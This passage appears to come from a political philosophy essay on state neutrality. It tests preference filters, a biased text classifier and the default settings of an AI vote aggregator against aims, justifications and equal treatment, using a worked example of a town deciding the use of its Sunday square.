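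Larmore bases neutrality on respect. As Tahzib presents Larmore's view, a state fails to respect a person if it coerces him and justifies the coercion by a religious or ethical doctrine that he might reasonably reject. The trader can recognise the patients' sleep as a reason even if he thinks the council gave the patients too much weight, but he cannot recognise the holiness of rest as a reason without giving up some of his own beliefs. He loses the same amount whichever reason the council gives, but on Larmore's view the reason affects whether the council has respected him.

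Schefczyk sets out an argument from respect in steps:

1. Interfering with a person's autonomous choice disrespects that person.
2. It is wrong to disrespect people.
3. Officials disrespect people when they interfere with autonomy in order to promote an ideal of life that others reasonably dispute.
4. So it is wrong for officials to interfere in this way.

Schefczyk considers a choice autonomous when a person makes it for decent reasons, which need not be the best ones. He borrows Sher's example of a man who can either marry the woman he loves or pursue a career for which he has only modest talent. The man would do better to marry, but he has decent reasons for choosing the career. Schefczyk thinks it would be wrong to push him into the marriage even if this would certainly improve his life.

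The first premise is too broad. Closing the square for the patients' sake interferes with the traders' autonomous choices just as much as closing it out of piety, so the premise implies that both closures are disrespectful. Schefczyk concludes only that the pious closure is. To reach that conclusion, he has to claim that interference disrespects people only when it is meant to override their own view of how to live. The argument then rests almost entirely on the third premise, which someone who doubted that officials' reasons matter would already doubt.

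Arneson rejects it, or something very close to it. In *Description of Research*, he writes that acting on a belief that someone is incompetent in some respect is never in itself wrongfully disrespectful if the available evidence justifies the belief. His claim is about competence, but it seems to extend to ways of life. On this view, officials who have good evidence that a way of life is bad for the people who lead it would do those people no wrong by acting on that judgement.

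Larmore would probably answer that reasonable people still disagree about the good life after considering all the evidence. This disagreement makes Arneson's condition harder to meet for religion than for competence, because officials can test whether a man can manage his money but have no comparable test for whether he is wrong about God. The disagreement does not show, however, that nobody's belief about the good life is justified.

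Arneson's deeper disagreement is about the purpose of justice. He has always resisted theories that allow a society to be just even if its members don't lead genuinely good lives. He thinks justice requires us to bring about good lives and distribute that good fairly, giving extra weight to people who would otherwise be badly off and to those who deserve more. In his view, opportunities matter only for what they lead to, so we would have no duty to provide one if we knew for certain that it would do nobody any good. On this account, a state has to consider what makes lives good, because that good is what it is supposed to distribute.

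*Liberal neutrality on the good* explains that defenders of neutrality often present it as a generalisation of religious tolerance. Arneson replies that we can keep religious tolerance without generalising it. Establishing a religion would surely deserve condemnation, but it also violates other principles of right that appeal to people whatever they think of neutrality. To test whether neutrality has any force of its own, we need a policy that violates neutrality but no other principle.

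Arneson imagines a society in which friendship is in decline, according to several measures used by social scientists. The government runs an advertising campaign in favour of friendship and adds the subject to the school curriculum. It also subsidises psychotherapy and anger management for people who feel they are bad at making friends and are unhappy about it. Some people may think a hermit's life is better, so the programme promotes a disputed conception of the good. Arneson does not think it is a bad policy, and most readers will probably agree.

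Defenders of neutrality could reply that lonely people fall ill more often, so the programme has a neutral justification in public health. But this only shows that a neutral reason is easy to find, since the government in the example acts because it thinks friendship is good. A better reply is that the therapy goes to people who want friends, and so helps them live as they themselves think best. This reply does not cover the advertisements or the lessons.

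Schefczyk holds that neutrality only forbids officials from promoting the idiosyncratic parts of people's conceptions of the good, and allows them to promote what all or almost all people value. On this view officials could probably promote friendship, even if a few people do not value it. This defence works for friendship, but it leaves defenders of neutrality to argue about which values are shared widely enough, and Schefczyk admits that people can reasonably disagree about that.

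The example is persuasive partly because few people oppose friendship and the programme is gentle. An advertising campaign for a weekly day of rest would look quite different in a town where 45 of 100 residents want a Sunday market. Arneson has made a good case against an absolute ban on acting for the sake of a disputed good, but it is much less clear that he has shown officials need no special caution when they take sides between ways of life that many of their citizens lead.

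Simon Clarke gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on respect, so even Arneson could accept it. In the same journal debate as Schefczyk, Clarke defends what Sher calls prophylactic neutrality, the idea that limiting the reasons on which a state may act makes oppression less likely. Officials who accept a reason for one decision can use it again for the next. If the council closes the square because rest is holy, it can use the same reason to close a silent bookshop across town, whereas concern for the patients would give it no ground to do so.

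Sher replies that legal rights already protect citizens from oppression, and that the United States combines such rights with state funding for the arts and other perfectionist policies. Clarke answers that these rights may make the state neutral on the most important matters and leave perfectionist policies only for lesser ones. He then argues by analogy with Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to believe in God because not believing risks so much. Some ideals, if true, might be so important that a perfectionist state would force people to live by them. His examples are a God who demands a certain form of worship and the view that only reproductive sex has value. We don't know whether any such ideal is true, so Clarke thinks we should give up the modest gains of perfectionism to avoid the risk.

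Clarke's argument, unlike Pascal's, does not rely on an infinite reward, so the size of the risk matters. Suppose perfectionist policies would bring a gain of 10 if no such ideal is true and a loss of 100 if one is, while neutrality brings neither. Perfectionism then has the better expected result if the probability of the loss is below 1 in 11, about 9%. Clarke himself mentions reasons to think this probability is low, including Locke's argument that force cannot produce sincere devotion. Neutrality is not perfectly safe either. As Sher notes, a government can oppress people in the name of prosperity or state security.

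The probability also differs between ideals. Governments have often forced people to worship in approved ways, but have hardly ever forced them to form friendships. On Clarke's argument, the limit on officials' reasons should be strict for religion and sex, but the limit for friendship could be loose enough to allow Arneson's programme.

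## Which test each kind of preference filter fails

A council that wants to avoid taking sides between ways of life could use no filter. It would count all 100 residents' ratings of the Sunday square as they stand, close the square for rest on a score of 560 points, and tell anyone who complained that it had only added up what people wanted.

### Counting everything

Many utilitarians would call this the neutral procedure. In a 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books, Ronald Dworkin explains that some of them, including R. M. Hare and John Harsanyi, defend utilitarianism on grounds of justice. They argue that politics treats people without favouritism only if it minimises suffering and maximises happiness overall. People whose talents nobody wants may do badly under this rule, but its defenders don't claim that these people or their ways of life are worth less. Dworkin, who isn't a utilitarian,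 makes the point against the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who thought neutrality alone was enough to refute the theory.

On this account, a council with no filter passes the tests of aim and justification. A trader who loses his market cannot say that the council set out to make commerce harder or ranked rest above commerce. He can complain about the effects, but any single use of the square would give some group the same complaint.

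How neutral it is to satisfy preferences also depends on what counts as a preference. Arneson separates three things that usually go together: a disposition to act, a feeling of desire, and a judgement about what is good for oneself. Where they conflict, he treats the person's sincere judgement of what is best for her as her preference. A trader might open his stall every Sunday and enjoy the bustle, but believe on reflection that his life would go better with a day off. By Arneson's definition, he prefers the day off, but an aggregator that learned his preferences from his behaviour would record that he prefers to work. Even without a filter, then, somebody has to decide which of the three the form or the software will record.

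Voorhoeve, who criticises Arneson's view, sets out a fuller version of it. On this version, a person's welfare is the degree to which she satisfies the preferences she would have on her own behalf after ideally long deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. This measure is attractive because a public body can use it to compare how well people are doing without endorsing anybody's conception of welfare as superior. But it is no longer an unfiltered count, because it leaves out whatever people want for others and lets someone correct what they want for themselves.

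Dworkin objects to counting external preferences, which are about what other people should do or receive, as well as personal preferences, which are about what one does or receives oneself. Of the 560 points for rest, 140 express the keepers' wish that other people rest too. Rest beats the market by only 120, so the keepers' view of how their neighbours should spend Sunday decides the outcome. A trader could object that each keeper had a vote on her own Sunday and part of a vote on his, while he had a vote only on his own.

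A defender of the unfiltered count could reply that every resident had the same scale and could use it for anything, so the traders were free to express preferences about how the keepers live. This is a fairly good answer by Patten's standard of equal inputs, but it does not answer Dworkin's complaint that some citizens are helping to settle how others should live. It is therefore disputable whether the unfiltered count passes the test of treatment.

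The unfiltered count is also the most useful baseline for judging a filter's effects, since comparing results with it shows what the filter changed. If the winner stays the same, the filter does not affect anyone's Sunday. If the winner changes from rest to the market, each trader gains 6 points, each keeper loses 10 and each musician loses 2.

### Preferences judged worthless

Suppose a designer thinks a day of rest is wasted, so she halves every point anyone gives to it. Rest falls from 560 points to 280, and the market wins with 440. This filter directly breaches neutrality of justification, because its only ground is a judgement about the worth of a way of life. It also fails the test of treatment, since a point for rest now counts half as much as a point for anything else.

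The designer could try to make the rule sound kinder by rewarding worthy preferences instead of penalising worthless ones. Goodin notes that some welfare economists have proposed giving "merit goods" more weight than people's desire for them justifies. In a single vote, rewarding and penalising produce the same ranking. If she doubles the points for the market and the concert and leaves those for rest unchanged, the totals are 880, 820 and 560, in the same order as 440, 410 and 280.

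The filter normally fails the test of aim too. It works by moving decisions away from what the keepers want, so a designer who installs it for that purpose intends their way of life to get less support. An unusual exception could be modelled on Goodin's suggestion that legislatures ban explicitly racist arguments from their debates while leaving members free to vote as their constituents wish. He admits that this would be little more than a polite fiction, but thinks it would still protect people's self-respect. A designer could do the same with ways of life she merely looks down on, deleting those ratings from the published report but still counting them in the decision. Her filter would pass the test of aim because she would not be trying to change what anybody gets, but her reason for it would still be a judgement of worth.

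A perfectionist can accept all these verdicts and deny that they count against the filter. If some ways of life are worthless, he will say, it is a bad test under which the council can't take that into account. He is disputing whether the council should be neutral, which doesn't change the verdicts. Patten makes a small exception for conceptions so bad that people are better off failing to live by them, but it would not help this designer, because nobody could seriously claim that wanting a quiet Sunday is one of them.

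### Other people's Sundays

In Dworkin's theory, as Goodin describes it, external preferences still count in the vote, but individual rights block the decisions they are likely to have produced. Dworkin thought it futile to tell legislators to ignore these preferences, because citizens would vote out legislators who did. An aggregator does not have to win elections, so its designer can exclude external preferences directly.

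In the Sunday vote, the filter deletes the 4 points that each keeper gives to other people's rest. Rest loses 140 points, so the market wins with 440 points, ahead of rest with 420 and the concert with 410. The keepers lose 40% of the points they gave to rest, while the traders and musicians lose none.

The filter can be justified without criticising the people whose preferences it excludes. In a reply to readers published in The New York Review of Books in July 1976, Dworkin denies that external preferences are bad in themselves, and adds that nobody could be a liberal without holding some. He claims that an argument from what people want should not rest on the popularity of such views, good or bad. One reader had objected that welfare programmes and charity depend on external preferences. Dworkin answers that a welfare programme may serve the community's preferences as a whole even if only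 personal ones count, and that an argument from fairness may independently justify it. Neither the majority's sympathy for the programme nor its hostility should affect the case for it.

With that defence, the filter passes the tests of aim and justification. It would fail the test of justification if its designer relied instead on Mill's enthusiasm for individuality.

Critics will say that the distinction between personal and external preferences already favours individualists. Thomas Nagel made a similar charge against Rawls in 1973. In a passage Patten quotes, he complains that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point assumes that the best anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", within the limits of other people's rights. A trader can express his ideal Sunday entirely as a personal preference, but a Sunday keeper who wants the whole town at rest can't, because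 her ideal includes what other people do. The filter therefore counts all of his ideal but only part of hers.

Patten answers Nagel by allowing neutrality to rest on values that are not neutral. This does not help much here, because the keeper wants to know why the council counts her neighbour's ideal in full and isn't asking for a neutral foundation.

Dworkin replies more directly. His 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books says that liberals must be neutral about the good life but need not be neutral about what makes a good society. A wish for a town that rests together is a view about society, so on his account liberals need not treat it neutrally. Raz would disagree, because he counts ideals of the good society among conceptions of the good, and Dworkin's own example gives Raz some support. Dworkin says that liberals may want a society whose members take an imaginative rather than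 a conformist approach to how they live. A keeper who follows her grandparents' customs would reasonably see this as a view about her life as well as about society.

Goodin offers a reason the keepers themselves might accept. People sometimes agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. This could be a fair bargain over many decisions. But on the question of the square, the keepers give up 140 points and the traders give up nothing. The keepers therefore have reason to agree only if they expect to need the same protection later, perhaps against neighbours who want them to be less devout.

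Part of the difficulty comes from drawing the line carelessly. A chess player's wish for an opponent concerns somebody else's behaviour, but it is also part of what she wants for herself. A keeper may want her neighbours to rest because she enjoys a quiet street and company at lunch, or because she thinks they are living badly. The designer could ask whether the keeper would still want the traders to stop if she were away that day and would never hear about it. Suppose this shows that 1 of each keeper's 4 points is for her own quiet. The filter then removes 105 points instead of 140, and rest wins with 455. So the result depends on how the designer classifies one of each keeper's ten points, which requires interpreting the keeper's religion.

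The critics seem to have the better case on treatment. The rule itself causes the keepers' trouble, as in Patten's example of unequal taxes, whereas his cricketers simply lack enough like-minded people. Dworkin would answer that the rule gives everyone the same control over her own Sunday, and people who care more about that control than about counting every preference will side with him.

A public meeting might have removed people's selfish preferences instead. Goodin describes Thai villages where people voted on public works quite differently from how they had said they would, and where concern for the community grew as they deliberated. He thinks people who decide things together tend to hold back their selfish preferences and express their public-spirited ones, which are the kind Dworkin's rule excludes.

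### Malice, envy and sadism

Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, proposed a narrower exclusion, covering antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. In a passage that Goodin quotes, Harsanyi argues that a decision-maker's only reason to satisfy other people's preferences is human sympathy, and that sympathy cannot oblige him to help sadists cause needless suffering, however many sadists there are and however much they would enjoy it. Goodin stresses that this excludes nobody from the decision, since the sadist's other preferences still count.

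Harsanyi's exclusion does not remove the keepers' 4 points, because they wish nobody ill, so rest wins with 560. A council that adopted it would close the square, while one that adopted Dworkin's would hold a market, though both might say they had only stopped people from meddling.

Excluding sadistic preferences passes the tests of aim, justification and treatment. A wish to make a neighbour suffer is a wish to wrong her, and that alone can justify the exclusion, without any claim that the sadist leads a worthless life. Someone who admired cruelty would reject the value of sympathy, but he would have little ground to call the exclusion non-neutral, because neutrality does not cover what citizens owe one another.

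Goodin adds an argument that is supposed to satisfy even the sadist. It draws on Jon Elster's account of Hegel's master, who gets no real satisfaction from being recognised by a slave whom he treats as a thing:

1. A sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than he enjoys kicking a dog.
2. He does so only because society recognises that people have a greater dignity.
3. If public policy degraded people as he demands, that recognition would disappear.
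4. So a council that ignores his demand protects something his own enjoyment depends on.

This argument fits a sadist who wants to bring down someone of high standing, but not one who simply likes to hear people cry out. It also takes a large step from one policy to the disappearance of all recognition. Harsanyi's argument doesn't need these assumptions and seems better.

Envy is a harder case because a resident who wants the richest stallholders to have less may resent their success or may think their share unjust. She would say she objects to an injustice, while her opponents would call her envious. A designer who labels every such wish as envy takes a side in a dispute about justice, and may also silence people whose way of life centres on equality.

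The ratings don't reveal spite, because a 0 looks the same whatever the motive. Suppose that each keeper gives the market 0 partly out of spite, and would have given it 4 if she had thought only of her own Sunday. To remove the spite, the designer has to replace each of these 0s with a 4, which raises the market's total to 580, enough to beat rest. This result depends on the hypothetical 4, which the designer could hardly find out by asking people how spiteful they are.

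### A discount to keep the peace

Suppose a crowd from another part of the city threatens to attack the keepers if the square closes for their sake. The councillors have nothing against the keepers and no opinion about their customs. To prevent violence, the councillors multiply every keeper's ratings by 0.6. The table compares the resulting totals with those of the earlier filters.

| Filter | Market | Concert | Closed for rest |
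|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 410 | 560 |
| Points for rest halved as worthless | 440 | 410 | 280 |
| External preferences dropped | 440 | 410 | 420 |
| Malice dropped, with nobody acting from malice | 440 | 410 | 560 |
| Keepers' ratings multiplied by 0.6 | 440 | 382 | 420 |

Rest gets the same total, and the market wins, whether the council drops external preferences or discounts the keepers. A resident who saw only the totals could not tell whether the council had applied Dworkin's principle or given in to a mob.

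The discount fails the test of treatment because it gives one group less say than the others. It also fails the test of aim. The crowd will stay calm only if the keepers lose, so their defeat is a step in the council's plan, not just a consequence it foresees. An official church whose peaceful benefits depended on converts failed the test of aim for the same reason.

On Patten's definition, the discount still passes the test of justification because the councillors' fundamental reason is public safety. Many readers will find this hard to accept. Dworkin describes a comparable case in his 1976 essay on university admissions in The New York Review of Books. In 1945 the University of Texas Law School rejected a black applicant named Sweatt because state law allowed it to teach only white students. Dworkin imagines an admissions committee with no racial prejudice that reaches the same decision.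 Its members believe that commercial law firms would lose clients if they hired black lawyers, and that alumni would stop donating if the school admitted a black student.

Dworkin refuses to dismiss these arguments as excuses. If they are sound, people without prejudice could accept them, so the fault must lie outside the committee's feelings, most naturally in the source of the harms the arguments cite. The school would lose money only because other people despised black students, and the committee would make Sweatt bear that loss. Similarly, public safety weighs against the keepers only because a crowd hates them. The councillors' own reason is neutral, but it gives weight to the crowd's judgement of the keepers, which the councillors would not be allowed to make themselves. Someone who thinks neutrality of justification should cover such borrowed judgements will say that the discount fails.

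Dropping external preferences would not reliably prevent this. A client who wants a white lawyer wants something for himself, so his preference counts as personal unless the designer traces it to his contempt for black people.

It would be more honest for a council that really fears bloodshed to count everyone in full, publish the result, and then announce that it is holding the market because it cannot keep the square safe. The keepers would still lose their day of rest, but they would know they had won the vote, and the city would know they had lost the day because of the crowd.

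### What people would want if they knew more

Goodin uses "laundering preferences" for corrections that appeal to a person's own preferences, properly understood, rather than to somebody else's idea of what is good for her. People sometimes choose on incomplete information. They may also have preferences about their preferences, like a smoker who wishes he did not want to smoke. Goodin thinks people are especially poor judges of their own interests when they must weigh probabilities or look far ahead, or when they have changed their wishes because they failed to achieve something.

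Suppose each trader gives the closure only 2 points because he thinks he would have nowhere else to sell. The city has reserved a side street for the stalls, and any trader who knew this would give the closure 5. Correcting the 45 ratings adds 135 points to rest. The correction passes the tests of aim and justification, since it depends on a fact about a street and helps the traders get what they want. It also passes the test of treatment if the designer checks every group's ratings for mistakes with the same care.

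Another designer also raises each trader's rating of the closure from 2 to 5, producing the same totals, but she does so because she believes that nobody who had truly experienced a quiet Sunday could prefer a market. Her "information" is the judgement that quiet is better. A trader who had spent many quiet Sundays and found them dull would not count as informed until he agreed with her. Her filter therefore fails the test of justification, and if she wants to spread the custom of resting, it also fails the test of aim.

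The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to give people the information and ask them again. If the traders hear about the side street and change their ratings, the council doesn't need to correct them. If they understand the information and keep their ratings, a designer who still corrects them is no longer supplying a missing fact. When asking again is impossible, for instance because an aggregator works from old records, the designer needs some other limit. She could restrict corrections to claims that people with rival conceptions of the good would agree on how to check. They can all go and look at the side street, but they have no agreed way to check whether God commands a day of rest, so the keepers' ratings would stand even if their belief were false. The drawback of this limit is that it leaves some errors in the count.

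Even the more careful definitions leave room for judgement. In Voorhoeve's account of Arneson's view, the ideal deliberator is calm and has all the pertinent information, but somebody must decide which information is pertinent. Calm is a good state for comparing rents, though a worshipper or a musician might say that she best understands what matters to her when she is not calm.

Goodin discusses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who knows the risks of the road vividly and still won't fasten his seat belt. Dworkin thinks we could safely predict that this refusal conflicts somewhere with the driver's plans for his life, since everyone needs health to pursue their plans. That may well be true of most drivers. But this driver is fully informed, so whoever overrules him is judging how much a small inconvenience should matter against a small risk of death, and a mountaineer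 or a soldier might reasonably weigh the two differently.

Whether a filter passes can depend on the reason for it, as Arneson's note on hard drugs illustrates. John Kaplan, who wrote on heroin policy, argued for prohibition partly on the ground that people with a hard drug habit cannot hold regular jobs. Arneson thinks this would be a good reason only if nobody in modern society would choose, on reflection, a life that ruled out steady work. An aggregator would fail the test of justification if it discounted wishes for such a life because the life was idle, but it would pass if it discounted one person's wish because he himself would reject that life on reflection. Applying the discount to everyone is more doubtful, because a few people might choose the life even after careful reflection, and Arneson says that a general ban raises hard questions of fairness.

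Goodin trusts public officials with these corrections more than many readers will. He argues that officials have no personal stake, so they do not share the individual's temptation to think that accidents happen only to other people. He also expects citizens to be grateful later for a correction that served them, and to punish officials at elections for one that did not. The point about accidents is good, but gratitude is weaker evidence, because people can grow used to what they get. If the city held a market every Sunday for thirty years, the keepers' children might be glad of it, but their gladness would be the kind of adaptation that Goodin elsewhere gives as a reason to distrust a preference.

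### A classifier with no view about Sundays

Suppose residents also write a few sentences to explain their ratings. The city has too many comments to read, so it uses a quality classifier, a program that learns from examples which texts people consider good. The aggregator multiplies each resident's ratings by the quality score of her comment. The keepers write in long sentences full of phrases from scripture, and the classifier gives their comments an average score of 0.6, while everyone else's get 1. If every keeper's comment scores exactly 0.6, the totals are the same as under the discount to keep the peace, and the market wins again.

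A writing style is not itself a conception of the good. If the low scores had gone to people from one valley who shared only a dialect, their complaint would be about equal standing as citizens, which is a matter of justice. When the style goes with a way of life, as it does for the keepers, the complaint is also about neutrality.

The designer wanted clear comments that officials could use, so her aim was neutral. The training objective was to predict the labels people had given the examples. It is a formula for measuring error, so it makes little sense to say that it favoured the traders. The labellers, however, were people following instructions. If they were told to mark down religious language because it was backward, the classifier has learned to apply a judgement about a way of life, and it fails the test of justification even if the designer never read the instructions. If they were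 asked only whether a stranger could follow the comment, the reason is neutral, though labellers who had never met a keeper might have applied it badly.

Suppose that an auditor now shows the city the difference in scores. From then on, the reasons of the person who retains the classifier matter more than those of the person who built it, because Kramer judges the aim of an old law by why people sustain it as well as why they enacted it. Knowing about the difference does not by itself make it part of her aim. She may retain the classifier because a new one would cost too much, and regret what it does to the keepers. Her response to an alternative would be better evidence. If she turns down an equally cheap and accurate classifier that scores the keepers fairly, their loss is probably part of why she prefers the old one.

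Neutrality of aim has a weakness as a test for trained filters, because a designer who never looks for such differences might seem to have the most neutral aim, which would give designers a reason not to look. A separate duty to check could make up for this, but that duty would come from fairness, not from the test.

On Patten's account, the classifier fails the test of treatment regardless of intent, because it accommodates one way of life less than the others. Dworkin's essay on admissions in The New York Review of Books supports a more lenient view. He distinguishes equal treatment, which is an equal share of some benefit or burden, from treatment as an equal, which is equal concern and respect. If one child is dying of a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable, a parent who flips a coin for the last dose of medicine does not show equal concern. Every law school admissions standard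 puts somebody at a disadvantage. Dworkin thinks a school may still adopt one if it can reasonably expect the community to gain more than it loses, counting the losers' disadvantage in full, and if no policy without a comparable disadvantage would achieve roughly the same gain.

Dworkin contrasts this with a school that charges double fees to a few middle-class students, chosen by lot, to pay for scholarships. That is wrong because the school could have raised the same money by spreading the cost. The classifier looks more like the double fees. To understand what the keepers wrote, the city can ask someone who knows their idiom to summarise it. Even if the city needs a score to decide which comments to read first, it does not need to multiply anyone's ratings by that score.

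The city could also correct the scores. The same essay reports Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas's suggestion that law schools could give aptitude tests less weight for some minority applicants, because the tests measured their ability less well. Dworkin calls this devious if a school deliberately uses it to reproduce a racial preference it does not want to admit. Similarly, correcting the classifier is neutral if the city raises the keepers' scores because the program misreads their prose, but not if it raises them by the same amount because the mayor wants the square closed.

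### What the designer has to write down

Anyone applying the tests needs a record of the reasons for a filter as well as its code, because the filtered totals alone cannot settle any of these verdicts. A multiplier of 0.6 on the keepers' ratings fails every test if the designer despises the keepers, passes at most the test of justification if she fears a crowd, and may pass the tests of both aim and justification if she does not yet know the multiplier exists.

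The designer should write down the main reason before she sees the results. Once she knows that one point in each keeper's ten decides between the market and rest, she will find it hard to classify that point honestly, and others will find it even harder to believe that she did. She should keep the unfiltered ratings and publish both sets of totals, broken down by group, so people can see whose ratings lost weight and whether it mattered. She should also record the alternatives she rejected and why, because rejecting a less unequal filter is often better evidence of an aim than an official statement is.

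Some filters need further evidence. Anyone who drops external or malicious preferences has to explain how she inferred people's motives from a number on a form, and anyone who corrects uninformed preferences has to state the missing fact and how she knows people would respond to it. For a trained classifier, the record should include the labellers' instructions, the scores for each group, the date the people in charge learned of any difference between groups, and their reason for keeping the classifier after that. Even a full record can contain lies, but a false reason written in advance is easier to expose than one invented afterwards, because later decisions may not fit it.

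The table shows the verdict on each filter, assuming its designer chose it for the most natural reason. The effect column compares each filter with an unfiltered count, and "disputed" marks verdicts on which informed people could reasonably disagree.

| Filter | Effect | Aim | Justification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Serves as the baseline; unequal from most others | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
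| Discounts preferences judged worthless | Fails | Fails, unless purely symbolic | Fails | Fails |
| Drops external preferences | Fails | Passes | Passes, but disputed | Disputed; probably fails |
| Drops malice, envy and sadism | Fails if the winner changes | Passes | Passes; disputed for envy | Passes; disputed for envy |
| Discounts a group to keep the peace | Fails | Fails | Passes, but disputed | Fails |
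| Corrects uninformed preferences | Fails if the winner changes | Passes for checkable facts | Passes for checkable facts; fails for contested values | Passes if every group gets the same scrutiny |
| Trained classifier that marks down one community's writing | Fails if the winner changes | Passes at first; disputed once someone knowingly keeps it | Depends on the labellers' instructions | Fails for Patten; disputed on Dworkin's view |

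## Why the defaults of an AI aggregator have unequal effects

A council that filters nobody's preferences still needs an aggregator with a voting rule, a scale for the form, a way to treat blank answers and a way to break ties. A default is whatever the aggregator does on these points when nobody has chosen otherwise, and it may just be the first setting a programmer entered. Even a default that treats every voter and every option alike can determine who gets the square.

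### Two kinds of symmetry

A rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when any two voters, such as a trader and a keeper, swap ballots. A rule has option symmetry if renaming the options only renames the result. For example, if such a rule picks the market, it must pick rest when "market" and "rest" are switched on every ballot.

Voting theorists call option symmetry "neutrality", as in Bubboloni and Gori's *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015). The name is unfortunate here because the condition concerns the options' labels. It stops a rule from favouring rest as such, but does not guarantee anything about how well the keepers will fare.

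Some of the filters for the square break one of these conditions. Multiplying the keepers' ratings by 0.6 breaks anonymity, because a ballot's weight then depends on who cast it. Halving every point for rest breaks option symmetry. An aggregator with no filter usually satisfies both conditions, but so do many rules that can give different results from the same ballots.

In the Sunday vote, the traders rank the market first, then the concert, then rest. The keepers rank rest first, then the concert, then the market, and the musicians rank the concert first, then rest, then the market. First-choice voting counts only favourites, so the market wins with 45 votes. In a runoff between the two leading options, the market and rest, rest wins by 55 to 45 because the musicians prefer it to the market. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. The concert wins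 with 120 points because nobody ranks it last.

| Rule | Market | Concert | Closed for rest | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 45 | 20 | 35 | Market |
| Runoff between the top two | 45 | – | 55 | Rest |
| Borda count | 90 | 120 | 90 | Concert |
| Sum of ratings | 440 | 410 | 560 | Rest |
| Sum of ratings, each person's rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 45 | 42 | 45 | Market and rest tie |
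| Highest minimum rating | 0 | 2 | 2 | Concert and rest tie |

All six rules satisfy both conditions, and each can reasonably be defended. First-choice voting picks the largest group's favourite. The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. Here it picks the concert, which also beats each rival head to head, the market by 55 to 45 and rest by 65 to 35. Yet the concert gets the fewest points when the system adds up ratings, because few residents are enthusiastic about it.

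The list of options also affects the result. Suppose the form offers a food market and a craft market, and the traders split 23 to 22 between them. Under first-choice voting, rest now wins with 35 votes, though no resident has changed her mind.

### The scale on the form

When the system adds up ratings, people who use more of the scale have more influence. A keeper's ratings run from 0 to 10, a trader's from 2 to 8 and a musician's from 4 to 8. A designer might therefore rescale each person's ratings so that her lowest becomes 0 and her highest becomes 1. After rescaling, a trader's ratings for the market, the concert and rest are 1, one third and 0, a keeper's are 0, 0.2 and 1, and a musician's are 0, 1 and 0.5.

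This removes rest's entire 120-point lead. The market and rest tie at 45, and the concert follows with 42. When options tie for the highest score, many programs return the first one listed, so the market would win if it were listed first in the spreadsheet.

Whether the designer should rescale depends on what the numbers mean. Rescaling is a useful correction if the keepers just tend to write more extreme numbers, but it discards information the council ought to have if they care more about Sunday than other people do. The designer can't tell from the form which is true. Rescaling also gives full influence to someone who hardly cares, since ratings of 5, 5 and 6 become 0, 0 and 1.

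The choice of scale also changes who gains by exaggerating. If the musicians gave the concert 10 and everything else 0, the plain sums would be 450 for the concert, 440 for rest and 360 for the market, so they would get their favourite. With rescaled ratings, the same exaggeration would lower rest to 35 and the market would win with 45, the result the musicians like least.

### Residents who do not answer

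Suppose only 15 of the 35 keepers return the form. The council knows how many keepers live in the town but not what the other 20 think.

| Treatment of the 20 missing forms | Market | Concert | Closed for rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 440 | 370 | 360 |
| Fill in 5 for every option | 540 | 470 | 460 |
| Weight the 15 keepers up to 35 | 440 | 410 | 560 |

Filling in the midpoint for the missing residents has the same effect as dropping them, because it adds 100 points to every option and leaves the gaps between the options unchanged. Any other number would do the same, provided it was the same for all three options.

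Weighting counts each keeper who answered as 35/15, or about 2.33, people. This restores the result of the full vote but breaks strict anonymity, because a keeper's form counts for more than a trader's. Weighting satisfies only a weaker condition, which Bubboloni and Gori define for committees divided into subcommittees. That condition requires equal power only among people in the same group.

Weighting also assumes that the silent keepers agree with those who answered, but the most devout keepers could be the most likely to reply. Without the missing forms, rest is 80 points behind the market, so it should win only if the 20 silent keepers would have rated it, on average, more than 4 points above the market. If they would have given the market 4, the concert 4 and rest 6, the market would win a complete vote and the weighted result would be wrong.

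A council could instead press everyone to answer, but people do not always have a view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should ask whether responses are preferences before asking how to combine them. They say responses range from genuine preferences to answers from people who have no opinion. A blank form may therefore reflect a person's views more accurately than a completed one.

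Partly completed forms cause a separate problem. Suppose all 35 keepers, who previously rated the market 0, return their forms but leave it blank because they refuse to rate Sunday trading. If the system adds up points, nothing changes and rest wins by 560 to 440. If it averages the ratings each option received, the keepers' refusal makes the market win, because its 440 points now come from only 65 people, an average of about 6.8, while rest averages 5.6.

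Changing how an aggregator handles blank answers does not help people who were never asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about language model developers, who optimise "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences" when they pool labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors.

### A tie that symmetry cannot break

A short proof shows that, for 100 people, no symmetric rule can remove the need for arbitrary choices.

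Suppose 50 residents rank the market first and rest second, the other 50 rank rest first and the market second, and all of them rank the concert last. The rule has to pick one option, and it must not pick the concert, because everybody prefers both of the others.

1. Suppose the rule picks the market.
2. Rename the market "rest" and rest "market" on every ballot. By option symmetry, the rule must now pick rest.
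3. The pile of ballots is the same as before, with 50 of each kind. The only difference is who cast which.
4. By anonymity, the rule must still pick the market.
5. Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the rule cannot pick the market. The same reasoning shows that it cannot pick rest.

This problem arises under conditions given by a theorem that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1983, and that Bubboloni and Gori restate and generalise. Suppose *n* voters each rank *m* options without ties. An anonymous rule with option symmetry can always pick one winner, and never pick an option that everyone ranks below the same other option, if and only if no whole number from 2 to *m* divides *n*, or equivalently, gcd(*n*, *m*!) = 1.

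With 100 residents and three options, no such rule exists, because 3! is 6 and the greatest common divisor of 6 and 100 is 2. A rule does exist for 101 residents, since the divisor is then 1. With 99 residents the divisor is 3, so the condition fails. For example, 33 people could rank market, rest, concert, another 33 rest, concert, market, and the last 33 concert, market, rest. Renaming each option as the next in the circle gives the same pile of ballots, so the rule cannot single one out. When the condition holds, every renaming that changes at least one option produces a different pile, so symmetry never forces a tie. The condition always fails when there are at least as many options as voters.

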